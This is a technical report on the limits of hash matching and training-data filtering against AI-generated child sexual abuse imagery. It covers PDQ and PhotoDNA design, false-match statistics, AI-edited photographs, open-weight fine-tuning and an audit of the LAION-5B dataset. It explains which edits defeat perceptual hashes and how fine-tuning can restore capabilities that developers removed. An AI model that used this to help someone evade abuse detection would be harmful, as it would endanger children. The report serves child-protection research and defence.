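# The limits of hash matching and training-data filtering against AI-generated child abuse imagery

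## Abuse imagery, hash lists and image generators: the background

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a person under 18. Online services find most of the CSAM they report by hash matching. Software computes a short string of bits, called a hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with a list of hashes from images that analysts have confirmed as illegal. This lets a service recognise a listed image without anyone looking at it again.

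Hash matching suits child abuse imagery because the same pictures keep circulating. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, describes an extreme case in its *2025 CyberTipline Report*: imagery of one child has circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions.

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered, wholly or partly, with a generative model. An image generator produces new pictures, which nobody has yet confirmed as CSAM. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) expected adult content indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon, and reported that people were already using the same models to make CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which does in Britain much of what NCMEC does in the United States, reported in *AI-Generated Child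 Sexual Abuse* (2026) that untrained viewers cannot tell current AI-generated abuse imagery from photographs. AI-generated files are still a small share of what its analysts act on, though the IWF (2026) found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Hash matching is unlikely to detect an AI-generated abuse image when it first appears. Developers can also keep abuse imagery out of the training data, but this protection is incomplete because a generator can combine things it learned separately.

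### From a report to a hash list

Companies report suspected CSAM far more often than members of the public do, since US law obliges US companies to report it once they become aware of it. The report goes to a hotline, a body with legal authority to receive and assess such material. At NCMEC, an analyst labels the image with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and other details that help police decide what to open first. Analysts review an image at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies.

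The British procedure is similar. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, an assessor grades every image by eye for severity, a separate team checks the grading, and software computes the hash. The IWF provides the list as both cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which can also match resized or lightly edited copies. British police also get the hashes through the government's Child Abuse Image Database, and IWF assessors grade images from that database for the IWF's own list.

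At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The IWF's list held about 3.2 million hashes and had 54 member organisations subscribed. The same image can be on both lists, so adding the two totals would be misleading. When someone uploads an image whose hash is on the list, a subscribing service computes the hash, finds the match, blocks the file and reports it. Services that use no list can't detect images this way, and in the United States using one is voluntary.

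NCMEC also runs hash matching on reports to its hotline, so that its staff see fewer duplicates and can focus on newer imagery, where a child may still be in danger.

Hash matching relies on a distinction between known and new material. Known material is what an authorised body has confirmed and added to a hash list. Everything else is new, whether a camera or a generator produced it. According to NCMEC's *Briefly* note on minimum safety measures for platforms, CSAM usually escapes matching because nobody has yet detected, confirmed and listed it. The same note cites an estimate from Google that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is known material. That figure describes only what Google catches, and a company that searches mainly with a list will catch mainly what is on the list, so the figure is little guide to how much new material goes undetected.

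An AI-generated image can be added to a hash list like any other. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, and under its procedure an image with that assessment gets a hash. Matching therefore works against generated files that people share after a hotline has seen them. It cannot catch an image the first time it appears, and generators can produce new images without the human review that limits how fast the list grows. The IWF added 317,101 newly identified images and videos to its list in 2025, and a person had to look at each one.

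### Three kinds of AI-generated material

The phrase "AI-generated" covers pictures with quite different relations to real children.

Some AI-generated abuse images are wholly synthetic, meaning that the model produces the entire picture and it depicts no particular child. NCMEC's *Briefly* note on generative AI points out that real abuse may still be involved, because the developer may have trained the tool on real abuse imagery.

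Others begin as a photograph of a real child, often innocent in itself, that someone alters into a sexual image. NCMEC is following cases across the United States in which a classmate made the image with an app built to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images.

Some generated images place a past victim, whose abuse was photographed years ago, in a scene that never took place. The IWF's analysts often recognise such an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim.

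*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) uses a coarser division, between fully and partially synthetic material, based on how an image was made. An image of a past victim can be either. For detection, it helps to treat images of past victims separately, because they show most clearly what a hash list covers. A hotline may have listed every known photograph of a child's abuse, but a newly generated image of the same child will match none of them, because the list holds fingerprints of files rather than people. An altered family photograph will not match either, because the original was lawful and so was never eligible for the list.

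### How an image generator learns

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns to do this from a training corpus of captioned images, which may number in the billions and are mostly gathered from the web. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers often scrape such collections with minimal cleaning, and that some corpora used to train popular models turned out to contain CSAM.

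Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are trained roughly as follows. Software adds random noise, like heavy static on a screen, to a picture from the corpus. The model receives the noisy picture with its caption and estimates what noise was added. The software compares the estimate with the true noise and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another, so that the next estimate is a little better. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the network develops useful intermediate features in the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard account for image models, in which early layers detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

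To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt. Each result is a new file, with no original that a hotline could have listed.

Image generators probably don't work mainly by storing their training pictures and reproducing pieces of them. A model with a few billion weights, trained on a few billion pictures, has about one weight per picture, whereas even a small photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of colour values. The weights can hold only patterns that many pictures share. Generators do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost intact, mainly one that occurs many times in the corpus, but this is not the normal case. A hash list might catch such a copy.

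Learning regularities also lets a model combine things that never appeared together in its training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Researchers call this concept fusion, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that it also applies to harmless pictures of children and adult sexual material. A model may therefore be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contains none, so a developer also has to consider which lawful pictures the data combines.

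### Open weights and fine-tuning

What a developer can do after training depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, users send prompts to the company's servers and get pictures back. The company can check both the prompts and the pictures, and it can repair or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and change it. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that open-weight models make up over half of commercially available foundation models (large general models on which others build), based on data from April 2025.

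Open release has clear benefits for research and competition, and most uses of these models are innocent. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model after release and that its built-in safeguards may not hold. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old copies.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Because the model already has broad visual knowledge, fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training, and hobbyists routinely use it to get a particular artistic style. This is a problem for child protection because fine-tuning can also teach a model what its developer deliberately left out of the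 training data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which models trained on carefully selected data resisted such tampering better, but they acknowledge that further training can still undo the protection. Filtering the training data therefore determines an open-weight model's initial abilities but only partly limits what it can do after fine-tuning.

### The harms that make detection matter

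The most direct harm falls on the children depicted. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page counts more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. The true number must be higher, since the count includes only identified children. For people whose abuse became known years ago, new pictures add to the abuse imagery even after the abuse has stopped. Clinicians have documented shame, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among victims of ordinary CSAM who know it is circulating. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think these effects almost certainly carry over to synthetic imagery, but say it is not yet clear whether such imagery causes a distinct pattern of trauma.

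Fabricated images can also be used for extortion, so a child who has never sent anyone an image can still be blackmailed. Kale and colleagues cite a study in which 13% of US victims of sexual extortion reported that the perpetrator had used AI to create the blackmail material, and an Australian survey of young people in which 41% of victims reported digitally manipulated material. The two figures measure different things, since manipulation need not involve AI. Even the lower figure shows that refusing to send pictures no longer protects a child completely.

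The burden on police is less visible. When a realistic image arrives, investigators have to work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. Time spent looking for a child who does not exist is taken away from helping real victims. Reports do not always label AI-generated images as such, partly because companies lack the information and partly because they fear applying that label to a picture of real, continuing abuse. Altering an image can also destroy background details that investigators use to find a location. The IWF also describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse came from a generator.

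Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the claims some people make that wholly synthetic images harm nobody, or even offer a substitute for offending, mainly because such material may normalise abuse and lead some users towards contact with children. The evidence that it leads to contact comes mostly from studies of offenders who used other CSAM, and research on AI-generated CSAM has barely begun. The argument that these images take up police time doesn't depend on how they affect users, and it applies to any realistic picture that reaches an investigator, including one that depicts no real child.

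### Where a defence can act

The law in most countries forbids nearly everyone, including AI researchers and developers, to possess or generate this material, with few exceptions. In 2026 a US appeals court recognised a narrow exception for images that depict no real person and are kept at home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts this exception with British law. Because of these bans, most of the evidence about defences is indirect, and comes from harmless stand-ins, from audits that avoid opening the images, or from counts by the few bodies permitted to view them.

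A defence can act at four points, which the following sections take up according to the evidence that exists for each:

- **The training corpus.** Before training, a developer can exclude websites that have hosted CSAM, match the remaining files against hash lists, and run a classifier, which is a trained model that scores how likely an image is to be illegal without needing a listed copy. A more drastic step is to leave out a whole lawful category, such as adult sexual material or pictures of children, in the hope of preventing concept fusion.
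- **The finished model.** A developer can try to change the weights so that the model no longer produces a given concept. For an open-weight model this has to happen before release.
- **The generating service.** A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and finished pictures. This check does not exist when somebody runs the model at home.
- **The sharing platform.** Services can match uploads against hash lists and run classifiers on the rest. A platform can do this whichever model produced the picture, including one running on a private computer, but only once somebody uploads the result.

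## Why a new image matches nothing: the design and testing of image hashes

According to *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a matching algorithm only checks whether a system has encountered the same image before. A hashing method is useful for this if it gives copies of a listed image hashes close to that image's hash, and gives all other images hashes far from it. A newly generated abuse image is one of these other images, whatever it shows, so a better hashing method more reliably places it far from every entry on the list.

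### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash scrambles a file's bytes so thoroughly that changing one pixel gives a completely different result. If two files have the same hash, a service can safely assume they are identical. Searching a list of hashes is also very fast, because the first eight bits rule out about 99.6% of unrelated entries.

Pictures rarely stay byte-for-byte identical as people pass them on. A messaging service may recompress a photograph, and a website may convert it to another format or shrink it. The picture looks the same afterwards, but the file has a new cryptographic hash.

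A perceptual hash avoids this problem because software computes it from the picture as it appears on a screen. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a very simple example. The software divides a greyscale picture into a five-by-five grid and works out the average brightness of each square. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for the rest. This produces a 25-bit hash, and recompressing the picture will change few or none of the bits.

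Such a hash records where a picture is light and dark, but not what those areas depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a good hash to look at closely because its code is public. Facebook released it in 2019 along with a companion for video, and Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older public hash, pHash, as its inspiration. The software computes a PDQ hash in five steps:

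1. It shrinks a large picture to at most 512 pixels a side and converts it to greyscale.
2. It smooths the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
3. It describes this grid as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform. Each pattern gets a weight, which is large when the light and dark areas of the picture line up with the pattern.
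4. It keeps a block of 16 by 16 weights, those of the broadest waves, and drops the rest.
5. It finds the median of these 256 weights and writes 1 for each weight above the median and 0 for each of the others.

Each step discards information. Converting to greyscale removes colour. Shrinking the picture and dropping the fine waves removes sharp detail, which is what compression alters most. Comparing the weights with their own median removes differences in overall contrast, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the same half of them above the median. The resulting hash records only the picture's rough composition.

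To compare two hashes, software counts the positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance. The usual advice for PDQ is to treat a distance of 31 or less as a match. Some users set the limit at 30, which gives the same matches for ordinary pictures because a normal PDQ hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of positions. A picture of a blank wall or an empty sky gives a nearly meaningless hash, so PDQ also produces a quality score that lets a service set such pictures aside.

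### The odds of a false match

Suppose each bit of a 256-bit hash were equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other bits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would then differ at 256 × ½ = 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

A match requires 31 differences or fewer, which is 97 below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. The chance of a false match is about 8 × 10⁻³⁸, the share of the 2²⁵⁶ equally likely patterns of agreement and disagreement that have at most 31 disagreements. Checking ten billion uploads against a list of 12 million hashes, roughly the size of NCMEC's, would take about 10¹⁷ comparisons and produce about 10⁻²⁰ false matches on average.

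On the same coin-toss assumption, the hash of a new abuse image would differ from the nearest of 12 million listed hashes in about 86 places. If a service raised its threshold from 31 to 86, the new image would probably match something, but so would a photograph of a cathedral, because its nearest listed hash is also about 86 places away. Unrelated hashes differ in so many places that false matches are rare, but this also prevents matching from detecting a new image, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that.

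Real hashes fall short of the ideal because their bits are not truly independent. Pictures tend to share a layout, with skies usually at the top and faces often near the middle. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) measured the effect in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. They compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, about 50 million pairs in all.

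PDQ's distances closely matched the coin-toss model, with an average of half the bits and a standard deviation of 8.2 instead of 8. But the closest pair differed in only about 10 bits, which has a probability of the order of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the model. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates beforehand, so the pair may have been two versions of one photograph. They also compared pictures that had all gone through the same compression or resizing, using 12.5 million pairs for each treatment. The closest pairs in those tests differed in 64 to 72 bits, while the model predicts a minimum in the mid-80s. Real pictures therefore come closer to one another than coin tosses would, but these pairs were still far outside the match threshold.

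A long hash doesn't guarantee such results. Blockhash, which also has 256 bits, had a standard deviation of about 20, the spread expected from only 41 independent bits. A hash based on colour did so badly that, in each of three groups of more than 20,000 pictures, every picture had the same hash.

Flickr photographs are also varied, and a collection of similar pictures is a harder test for a hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, studied NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple developed for detecting CSAM. If its bits were random and independent, it would take about 2⁴⁸ pictures for two to share a hash by accident. The researchers found several such collisions among 2¹⁶ pictures of human faces, or about 65,000. Those pictures form about two billion pairs, so collisions were rare per pair but far more common than the length of the hash suggests.

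Abuse imagery also has recurring compositions. When Australian researchers hashed confirmed abuse images with PDQ, some bits came out as 1 noticeably more often than others, and this unevenness was stronger than in a mixed collection. False match rates measured on holiday photographs may therefore understate the rate for lawful pictures that resemble abuse imagery in layout, such as adult pornography. Accidental matches don't help detect new abuse material, because they are about as likely to hit a lawful picture with the same layout.

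### PhotoDNA, as far as its design is public

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. McKeown and Buchanan call it the de facto standard for detecting CSAM, but they could not include it in their tests because Microsoft controls access. Microsoft has never published the full design. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) pieces together a probable account from the developers' papers and a Microsoft presentation.

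On this account, the software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. The whole hash therefore has 36 × 4 = 144 numbers. PDQ describes a picture by broad waves and PhotoDNA describes it by edges, but both record the picture's layout rather than its subject.

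PhotoDNA hashes are usually compared by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Each hash has 144 numbers from 0 to 255, so a distance of 150 corresponds to a typical difference of 12.5 per number (150/√144). Steinebach knew of no official threshold, so each user has to choose one.

To see how the choice of threshold affects matching, he took 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, which is a hard test because the pictures resemble one another. He made compressed copies and counted how many still matched their originals at each threshold, and how many originals falsely matched a different original.

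| Match threshold | Compressed copies that matched | Photographs with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.55% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 500, almost a fifth of the photographs had a false match. Steinebach considered a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but added that a service checking billions of pictures against a much larger list might need a lower one, which would miss more copies.

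He also compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it, a correct match. The next pair, at 221, were two photographs from the same series, taken moments apart. More distant pairs included giraffes in one scene, with their heads in different positions. A new photograph from a known series may therefore match a listed one if the camera and the people in front of it have hardly moved. A perceptual hash can detect a new image only in this situation, where a near-identical picture is already on the list.

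Steinebach was sceptical of a much-repeated claim, which he attributes to NCMEC, that PhotoDNA has a false positive rate below one in a trillion and misses fewer than 2% of copies. He suspected that the first figure was based on a mix of measurement and mathematical assumptions. His own test made about 96 million comparisons, far too few to confirm or refute a rate of one in a trillion. It also matters whether the rate applies to each comparison or to each uploaded picture. With a list of 12 million hashes, one false match per trillion comparisons would mean about 12,000 false matches per billion uploads, while one per trillion uploads would mean practically none.

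### How well copies match in laboratory tests

Most tests of perceptual hashes use ordinary photographs, because few researchers may lawfully handle abuse imagery. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a study from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, is the main exception. It tested Facebook's two hashes on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten police investigations. Officers had reviewed every file and classed it as child exploitation material. The researchers altered each file automatically, hashed the original and the altered copy, and measured the distance between the two hashes.

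At a threshold of 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of images converted to another file format, and in almost 95% of cases the hash did not change at all. It also matched nearly all copies reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side. Results worsened as the copies shrank further, and the hash was unreliable at 32 pixels, where a person can hardly make out the content either. Adding a short piece of text across one corner usually changed fewer than 20 bits of the hash, which is within the threshold.

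PDQ did worse on edits that covered much of the picture or changed its geometry. In one test, which the researchers called an extreme example, it missed just over half of the altered copies. This happens because PDQ records which parts of the frame are light and dark, and moving the content within the frame changes that record almost everywhere. Software can compute extra hashes for several variants of each picture, but Dalins and colleagues found that this helped only with a threshold near 60, which slows the search and raises the risk of false matches.

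The video hash, TMK+PDQF, computes a version of PDQ for frames throughout a video and combines them into weighted averages that also capture timing. It recognised every video after a change of format, resolution or data rate. It again did much worse when an edit inserted material or removed part of the frame.

The great strength of this trial is that it used the real material. It says little about false matches, however, because the researchers did not report how often PDQ confused different pictures. McKeown and Buchanan's study fills that gap for ordinary photographs and allows a comparison between hashes. They altered 250,000 of their Flickr pictures and recorded the average share of bits that changed:

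| Hash | Length in bits | Unrelated pictures | Heavy compression | Enlargement by half | Small thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 | 50.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| pHash | 64 | 49.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 49.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Blockhash | 256 | 49.2% | 0.95% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

PDQ's threshold of 31 bits corresponds to a distance of 12%, so the average copy in each of these columns is well within it. But for almost every hash and every edit, McKeown and Buchanan found at least one picture whose copy was very far from the original. Under the most damaging edit they tried, the average PDQ distance between a picture and its own copy was 49.75%, about the same as between unrelated pictures.

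Some of that loss is recoverable. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance Exploring Spatial Encoding in Perceptual Hashes*, left the hashes unchanged but compared them by rows and columns of the 16 by 16 block instead of bit by bit. For one geometric edit, this improved pHash and PDQ by 49 percentage points on a standard measure of how well they separate copies from unrelated pictures. Steinebach mentions a June 2023 Microsoft notice about a PhotoDNA update that deals with certain geometric edits. Such improvements help services recognise more copies of listed pictures.

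All these experiments concern the changes that pictures undergo in ordinary use, and researchers have shown that people can also defeat perceptual hashes deliberately.

### Photographs altered with AI

Generative tools can start from a photograph and change part of it, which makes it harder to distinguish a copy from a new picture. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) divides the methods into masked inpainting, in which the model changes only a marked region, and full regeneration, in which it replaces large regions or whole components of the picture. Full regeneration is often the default in simple tools such as chat interfaces.

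Hash matching depends on how much of an image's composition survives editing. In *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting*, Steinebach and Yannikos (2025) tested PhotoDNA, Blockhash and two other hashes on inpainted pictures. The hashes often missed changes that completely altered a picture's meaning, yet were overly sensitive to trivial changes in framing. One would expect this from hashes that record the layout of light and dark areas. Replacing a small object with another of similar brightness changes a few bits at most, however much the change matters to a viewer.

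An altered photograph may therefore still match its source if the edit is local and leaves the framing and most of the light and dark areas unchanged. It probably won't match if the tool has replaced the background, moved the people or redrawn the whole scene. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the picture, the hash and the threshold. When the source is a known abuse image, a service that has the original on its list may also catch a locally edited version. Such a match doesn't help with an altered family photograph, because the lawful original is on no list.

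Because perceptual hashes tolerate local edits, they can also flag innocent images. Suppose a hotline confirms an altered photograph as CSAM and lists its perceptual hash. The innocent original, which the child's family may have posted years ago, could then match that entry. A cryptographic hash would distinguish the two files but miss recompressed copies of the illegal one. A reviewer can catch the error by looking at the matched image, but the risk of such errors is one reason not to treat a perceptual match as proof.

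*EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method that can establish whether a suspicious picture was made from a particular original. Software describes both pictures and turns the descriptions into an editing instruction, which several candidate AI editors then apply to each picture. If one of these editors made the suspicious picture from the original, its new outputs should closely resemble the suspicious picture. The method measures that resemblance in six ways, including pHash, and a trained model combines the scores. The method performed well with five editing models on six datasets and clearly beat the older methods that Jiang and colleagues adapted for comparison.

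This method could help an investigator who already has both pictures, but it cannot replace a hash list. It only works if the investigator knows which original to test, and it runs every candidate editor twice for each pair, which is impractical for a list of millions. Applying it to abuse imagery would also mean generating more such imagery, which is illegal for almost everyone.

### What listing a generated image achieves

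Hash matching is still useful for its original purpose, finding copies of known images. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, judged PhotoDNA relatively robust to image manipulation, with excellent false positive rates that keep the workload manageable for the people who act on its results. Shenkman and colleagues, writing for a civil liberties organisation, were much more critical of automated moderation but also considered matching well suited to content that circulates repeatedly.

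Once a hotline has confirmed and listed a generated image, software can use its perceptual hash to recognise compressed and resized copies, just as it can for a photograph. The measurements above should apply to these copies, since neither PDQ nor PhotoDNA depends on whether a camera made the picture. Listing generated images is therefore as worthwhile as listing photographs, and it limits the circulation of fabricated pictures of a real child.

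How much hash matching achieves depends on how people share the material. If many people pass on the same generated image, a single listing can stop nearly all the later copies. But if someone generates a thousand images and shares each only once, listing them afterwards stops nothing. Two outputs from the same prompt may show the same kind of scene, but if their compositions differ, each needs its own review and entry.

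*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a way to deal with part of this problem, in which a generating service registers a hash of each picture when it creates it. A platform that later receives a copy can check it against the register, using encryption methods that protect the privacy of the query. No one has to see a picture before its hash goes on this kind of list. But a match would show only that the picture came from a participating generator, which is also true of many harmless pictures, so a separate check would still be needed to establish that it was illegal. The scheme also depends on the generator's operator taking part, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the registration out.

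### Matching by content

A perceptual hash records only a picture's layout, and an obvious remedy is to compare what pictures show by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a picture, and the network is trained to give similar lists to pictures with similar content. Jiang and colleagues use both kinds of comparison. They use pHash to measure whether two pictures have similar structure, and a score from CLIP, a widely used embedding model, to measure whether the pictures depict the same objects or scenes even when they look different.

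Two very different photographs of one hamburger, as in Ofcom's example, would be far apart in PDQ but close together in an embedding. A new abuse image could similarly be close to listed images in an embedding because of what it shows, without being a copy of any of them.

Comparing embeddings produces more false matches than perceptual hashing does. All photographs of hamburgers lie fairly close to one another, and lawful pictures can likewise share much of their content with illegal ones. Photographs of children at home or at the beach may resemble one part of an abuse image, and adult pornography may resemble another. A threshold wide enough to catch unseen abuse images will also catch some of these lawful pictures. A perceptual match is strong evidence that a file contains the same picture an analyst has already judged, whereas closeness in an embedding is evidence only that two files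 contain similar things, so somebody still has to decide whether the new one is illegal.

Loosening an ordinary perceptual hash does not give the same benefit. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, used a 64-bit pHash to look for duplicates. At a distance of 2, the hash grouped visually indistinguishable copies, and at 4 it still grouped versions of one picture with slightly different resolution or colour. Above 4, it increasingly mixed in unrelated pictures that shared only a general layout. A service that raised its threshold to find new abuse images would find pictures with a similar arrangement of light and dark.

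Some hashes, such as NeuralHash, fall between the two approaches. NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce an embedding, then converts it into 96 bits. In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, it was the hash least affected by edits overall, and in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's, it produced collisions between different faces. These results fit the idea that greater tolerance leads to more false matches. But NeuralHash is also much shorter than PDQ, and the tests can't separate the effect of its length from that of its tolerance.

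*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* also builds its hash on image features, and finds that it handles changes of framing and colour better than conventional hashes do. Its best-case calculation resembles the one for PDQ. If every bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two random pictures share a k-bit hash with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. But this assumption cannot hold for pictures of similar things, because a hash that captures content is designed to give them similar hashes.

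Reverse image search engines, which look for earlier appearances of a picture, combine hashing with other techniques. Frick, Stein and Wallrabenstein tested current engines and still found several shortcomings, which generative AI makes more pressing.

Embeddings are therefore more useful for finding candidates than for blocking files automatically. A researcher can use them to find a suspicious picture's nearest neighbours in a dataset. A classifier goes further and learns the boundary between categories from examples.

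Switching to such methods is also difficult in practice. Ofcom knew of no way to migrate a hash list from one function to another without the original files. Conversion is sometimes possible within one family of functions. In *Efficient Hash Lookup for PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) converted the 144 numbers of existing PhotoDNA hashes directly into 300 bits, which software can compare much faster without losing accuracy. But an embedding cannot be computed from a PhotoDNA hash, because the hash has discarded information about content that the embedding needs. To build a list of embeddings, a body with legal authority to hold the original images would have to process them again, and where nobody has kept the originals, the old entries could not be carried over.

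## What audits found in training datasets

Hash lists and embeddings can also be used to search image generators' training data. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used both to look for CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset that supplied training images for Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator. He found 3,226 suspected entries among some 5.8 billion, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

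### A dataset made of links

LAION is a German non-profit that builds open datasets and models for research. It made LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software collected the address of each image on those pages and its alt text, which describes the image for people who cannot see it. A model then compared each image with its text and dropped the pairs that clearly did not match.

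The result was an enormous table. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview in which Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the table and his audit of it. Each row holds a link, a caption, the image's dimensions and a few predicted values. One of these is an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1, a classifier's estimate of how likely the image is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable.

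The table lists links to images rather than the images themselves, so a developer downloads it and then fetches the images from the web. Two developers who do this a year apart get different collections because some links stop working in the meantime. LAION cannot correct a collection that somebody else has already downloaded.

LAION tried to keep illegal images out. LAION (2023) called its filters rigorous and noted that it had published them in 2021. According to Thiel, LAION used the embedding model CLIP to identify what each image showed, then checked the result against a list of unwanted terms. He found some of the terms sensible, but others were legal concepts, which an image model has not really learned. He thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child protection organisation. That is a little optimistic, since even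 perceptual hashes miss some altered copies.

People at LAION knew that the filters might miss some abuse imagery. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), LAION's lead engineer wrote in a 2021 chat that the team had tried to remove links to it but could not guarantee that it had found them all. In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a company that hosted the dataset. Seven months later one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Nobody had tried to count such entries, partly because the law forbids most researchers to search for them.

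### Searching without looking

Thiel's audit began in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a disturbing caption in the dataset. Thiel checked a first sample with PhotoDNA and got no matches.

He used PhotoDNA as an online service. A user submits a link, Microsoft's servers fetch the picture and compare its hash with the list, and the user learns whether it matched. This suited Stanford, whose staff could not lawfully view the material and did not want to download it. But the service accepts only five queries a second by default, and at that rate checking 5.85 billion links would take about 37 years.

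Thiel therefore searched selectively, starting with the entries that LAION's own classifier had given the highest unsafe scores and also using keywords in the captions. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that he examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5 percent of the dataset.

Links that matched went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's tipline and is able to view such images. Its analysts sorted out false matches, recorded the type of abuse, and noted where they could not judge a person's age by eye. Thiel needed this check both for the count and for his next step, a wider search that would use the confirmed images as starting points. A false match among them would have led the search to similar, irrelevant images.

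The wider search used existing embeddings of LAION's images. For each confirmed image, software retrieved the entries with the closest embeddings, and Thiel then submitted these nearest neighbours to PhotoDNA.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports the results for one segment of the dataset. The first pass checked entries with high unsafe scores and produced 27 PhotoDNA matches. A search for neighbours of those 27 found 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, representing 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. This raised the segment's total from 27 to 115. About one in 22 live neighbours matched, whereas the whole audit found roughly one suspected entry per 1.8 million in the dataset.

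The 88 extra matches were all known images, because Thiel used the embeddings only to choose which entries to check and relied on PhotoDNA to confirm matches. To find images on no list, he ran entries that PhotoDNA had not flagged through a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection software. He did this in a temporary cloud environment, and the links with the highest scores went to C3P. Thiel reports that outside parties verified many of the new candidates his methods produced.

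The last method compared the cryptographic hash of each image, which LAION included in its metadata, with a database of hashes of known CSAM that NCMEC let Thiel access. This method finds only exact copies, but it doesn't require the images themselves, so it can be used even when a link no longer works. Thiel considered it a poor method that was useful only because the dataset was so large.

### Why 1,008 is a minimum

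People with the authority to judge the entries had confirmed 1,008 of them. The figure of 3,226 also includes suspected entries without that confirmation, some of which may be false positives. The firm lower bound is therefore 1,008, but there are several reasons to think the true number was higher.

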